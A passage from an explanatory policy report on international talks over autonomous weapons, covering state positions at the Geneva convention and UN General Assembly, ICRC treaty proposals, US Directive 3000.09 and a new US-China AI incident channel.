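| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Adopted mandate | Text whose legal force is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians.

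Russia also opposes binding rules. Sauer quotes its 2019 position that faithfully applying existing law can deal with the concerns. Reuters reported that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings in Geneva to be cancelled. The conference never adopted its agenda.

The seven states proposing a protocol said that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements during treaty talks, not in another round of discussion. Reuters counted about 100 countries that supported binding rules at the conference. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters worldwide. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol. Ukraine's position counts against Zając's argument that critics are asking countries such as Ukraine to give up a defence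 they need, although a government can back a treaty because it expects the treaty to bind its enemy too.

The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a protocol, whereas a majority in the UN General Assembly can outvote objectors. On 29 October, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the convention's members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots had already named the Assembly as a possible place to negotiate.

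A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would put obligations on Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Members can also leave a treaty when a rival stays out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Still, most of that treaty's members have stayed, and they destroyed tens of millions of mines.

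### What a Geneva instrument might limit

Because the group's work is still confined to humanitarian law, an instrument would affect strategic stability only indirectly. For example, limiting a patrol's area protects civilians and also reduces encounters with a rival's weapons. The report's measures against automation bias could also help in a nuclear crisis if armies applied them there.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a future treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. It says this prohibition had wide support in the group but was left out of the final report. Such a ban would address the critics' main technical worry, but to apply it, governments would have to agree on how much uncertainty to allow.

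A second proposal, in the ICRC's (2026) working paper for the group's last session, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which excludes a house or bridge that an army is using. The restriction should protect many civilians. But missile launchers and early-warning radars are also military by nature, so it would still allow the attacks that most threaten nuclear stability. Governments that want to prevent those attacks would need an additional rule, either in the Geneva text or in an agreement among the nuclear powers.

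### American policy and the channel with China

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. This unilateral restraint should reduce accidents whatever other countries do, but a rival has little reason to rely on it because the United States can change the directive without anyone else's agreement.

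The United States has also begun talks with China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

The channel could be useful if an autonomous vessel opened fire in the South China Sea, provided that both governments treated this as an AI incident and had people with authority over their forces take the call. It does not restrict any weapon. How useful it was in a crisis would depend on how quickly someone answered, and the balloon affair is a reason to rehearse answering beforehand. The two navies could start by reporting harmless incidents, such as a drone losing contact with its operators.
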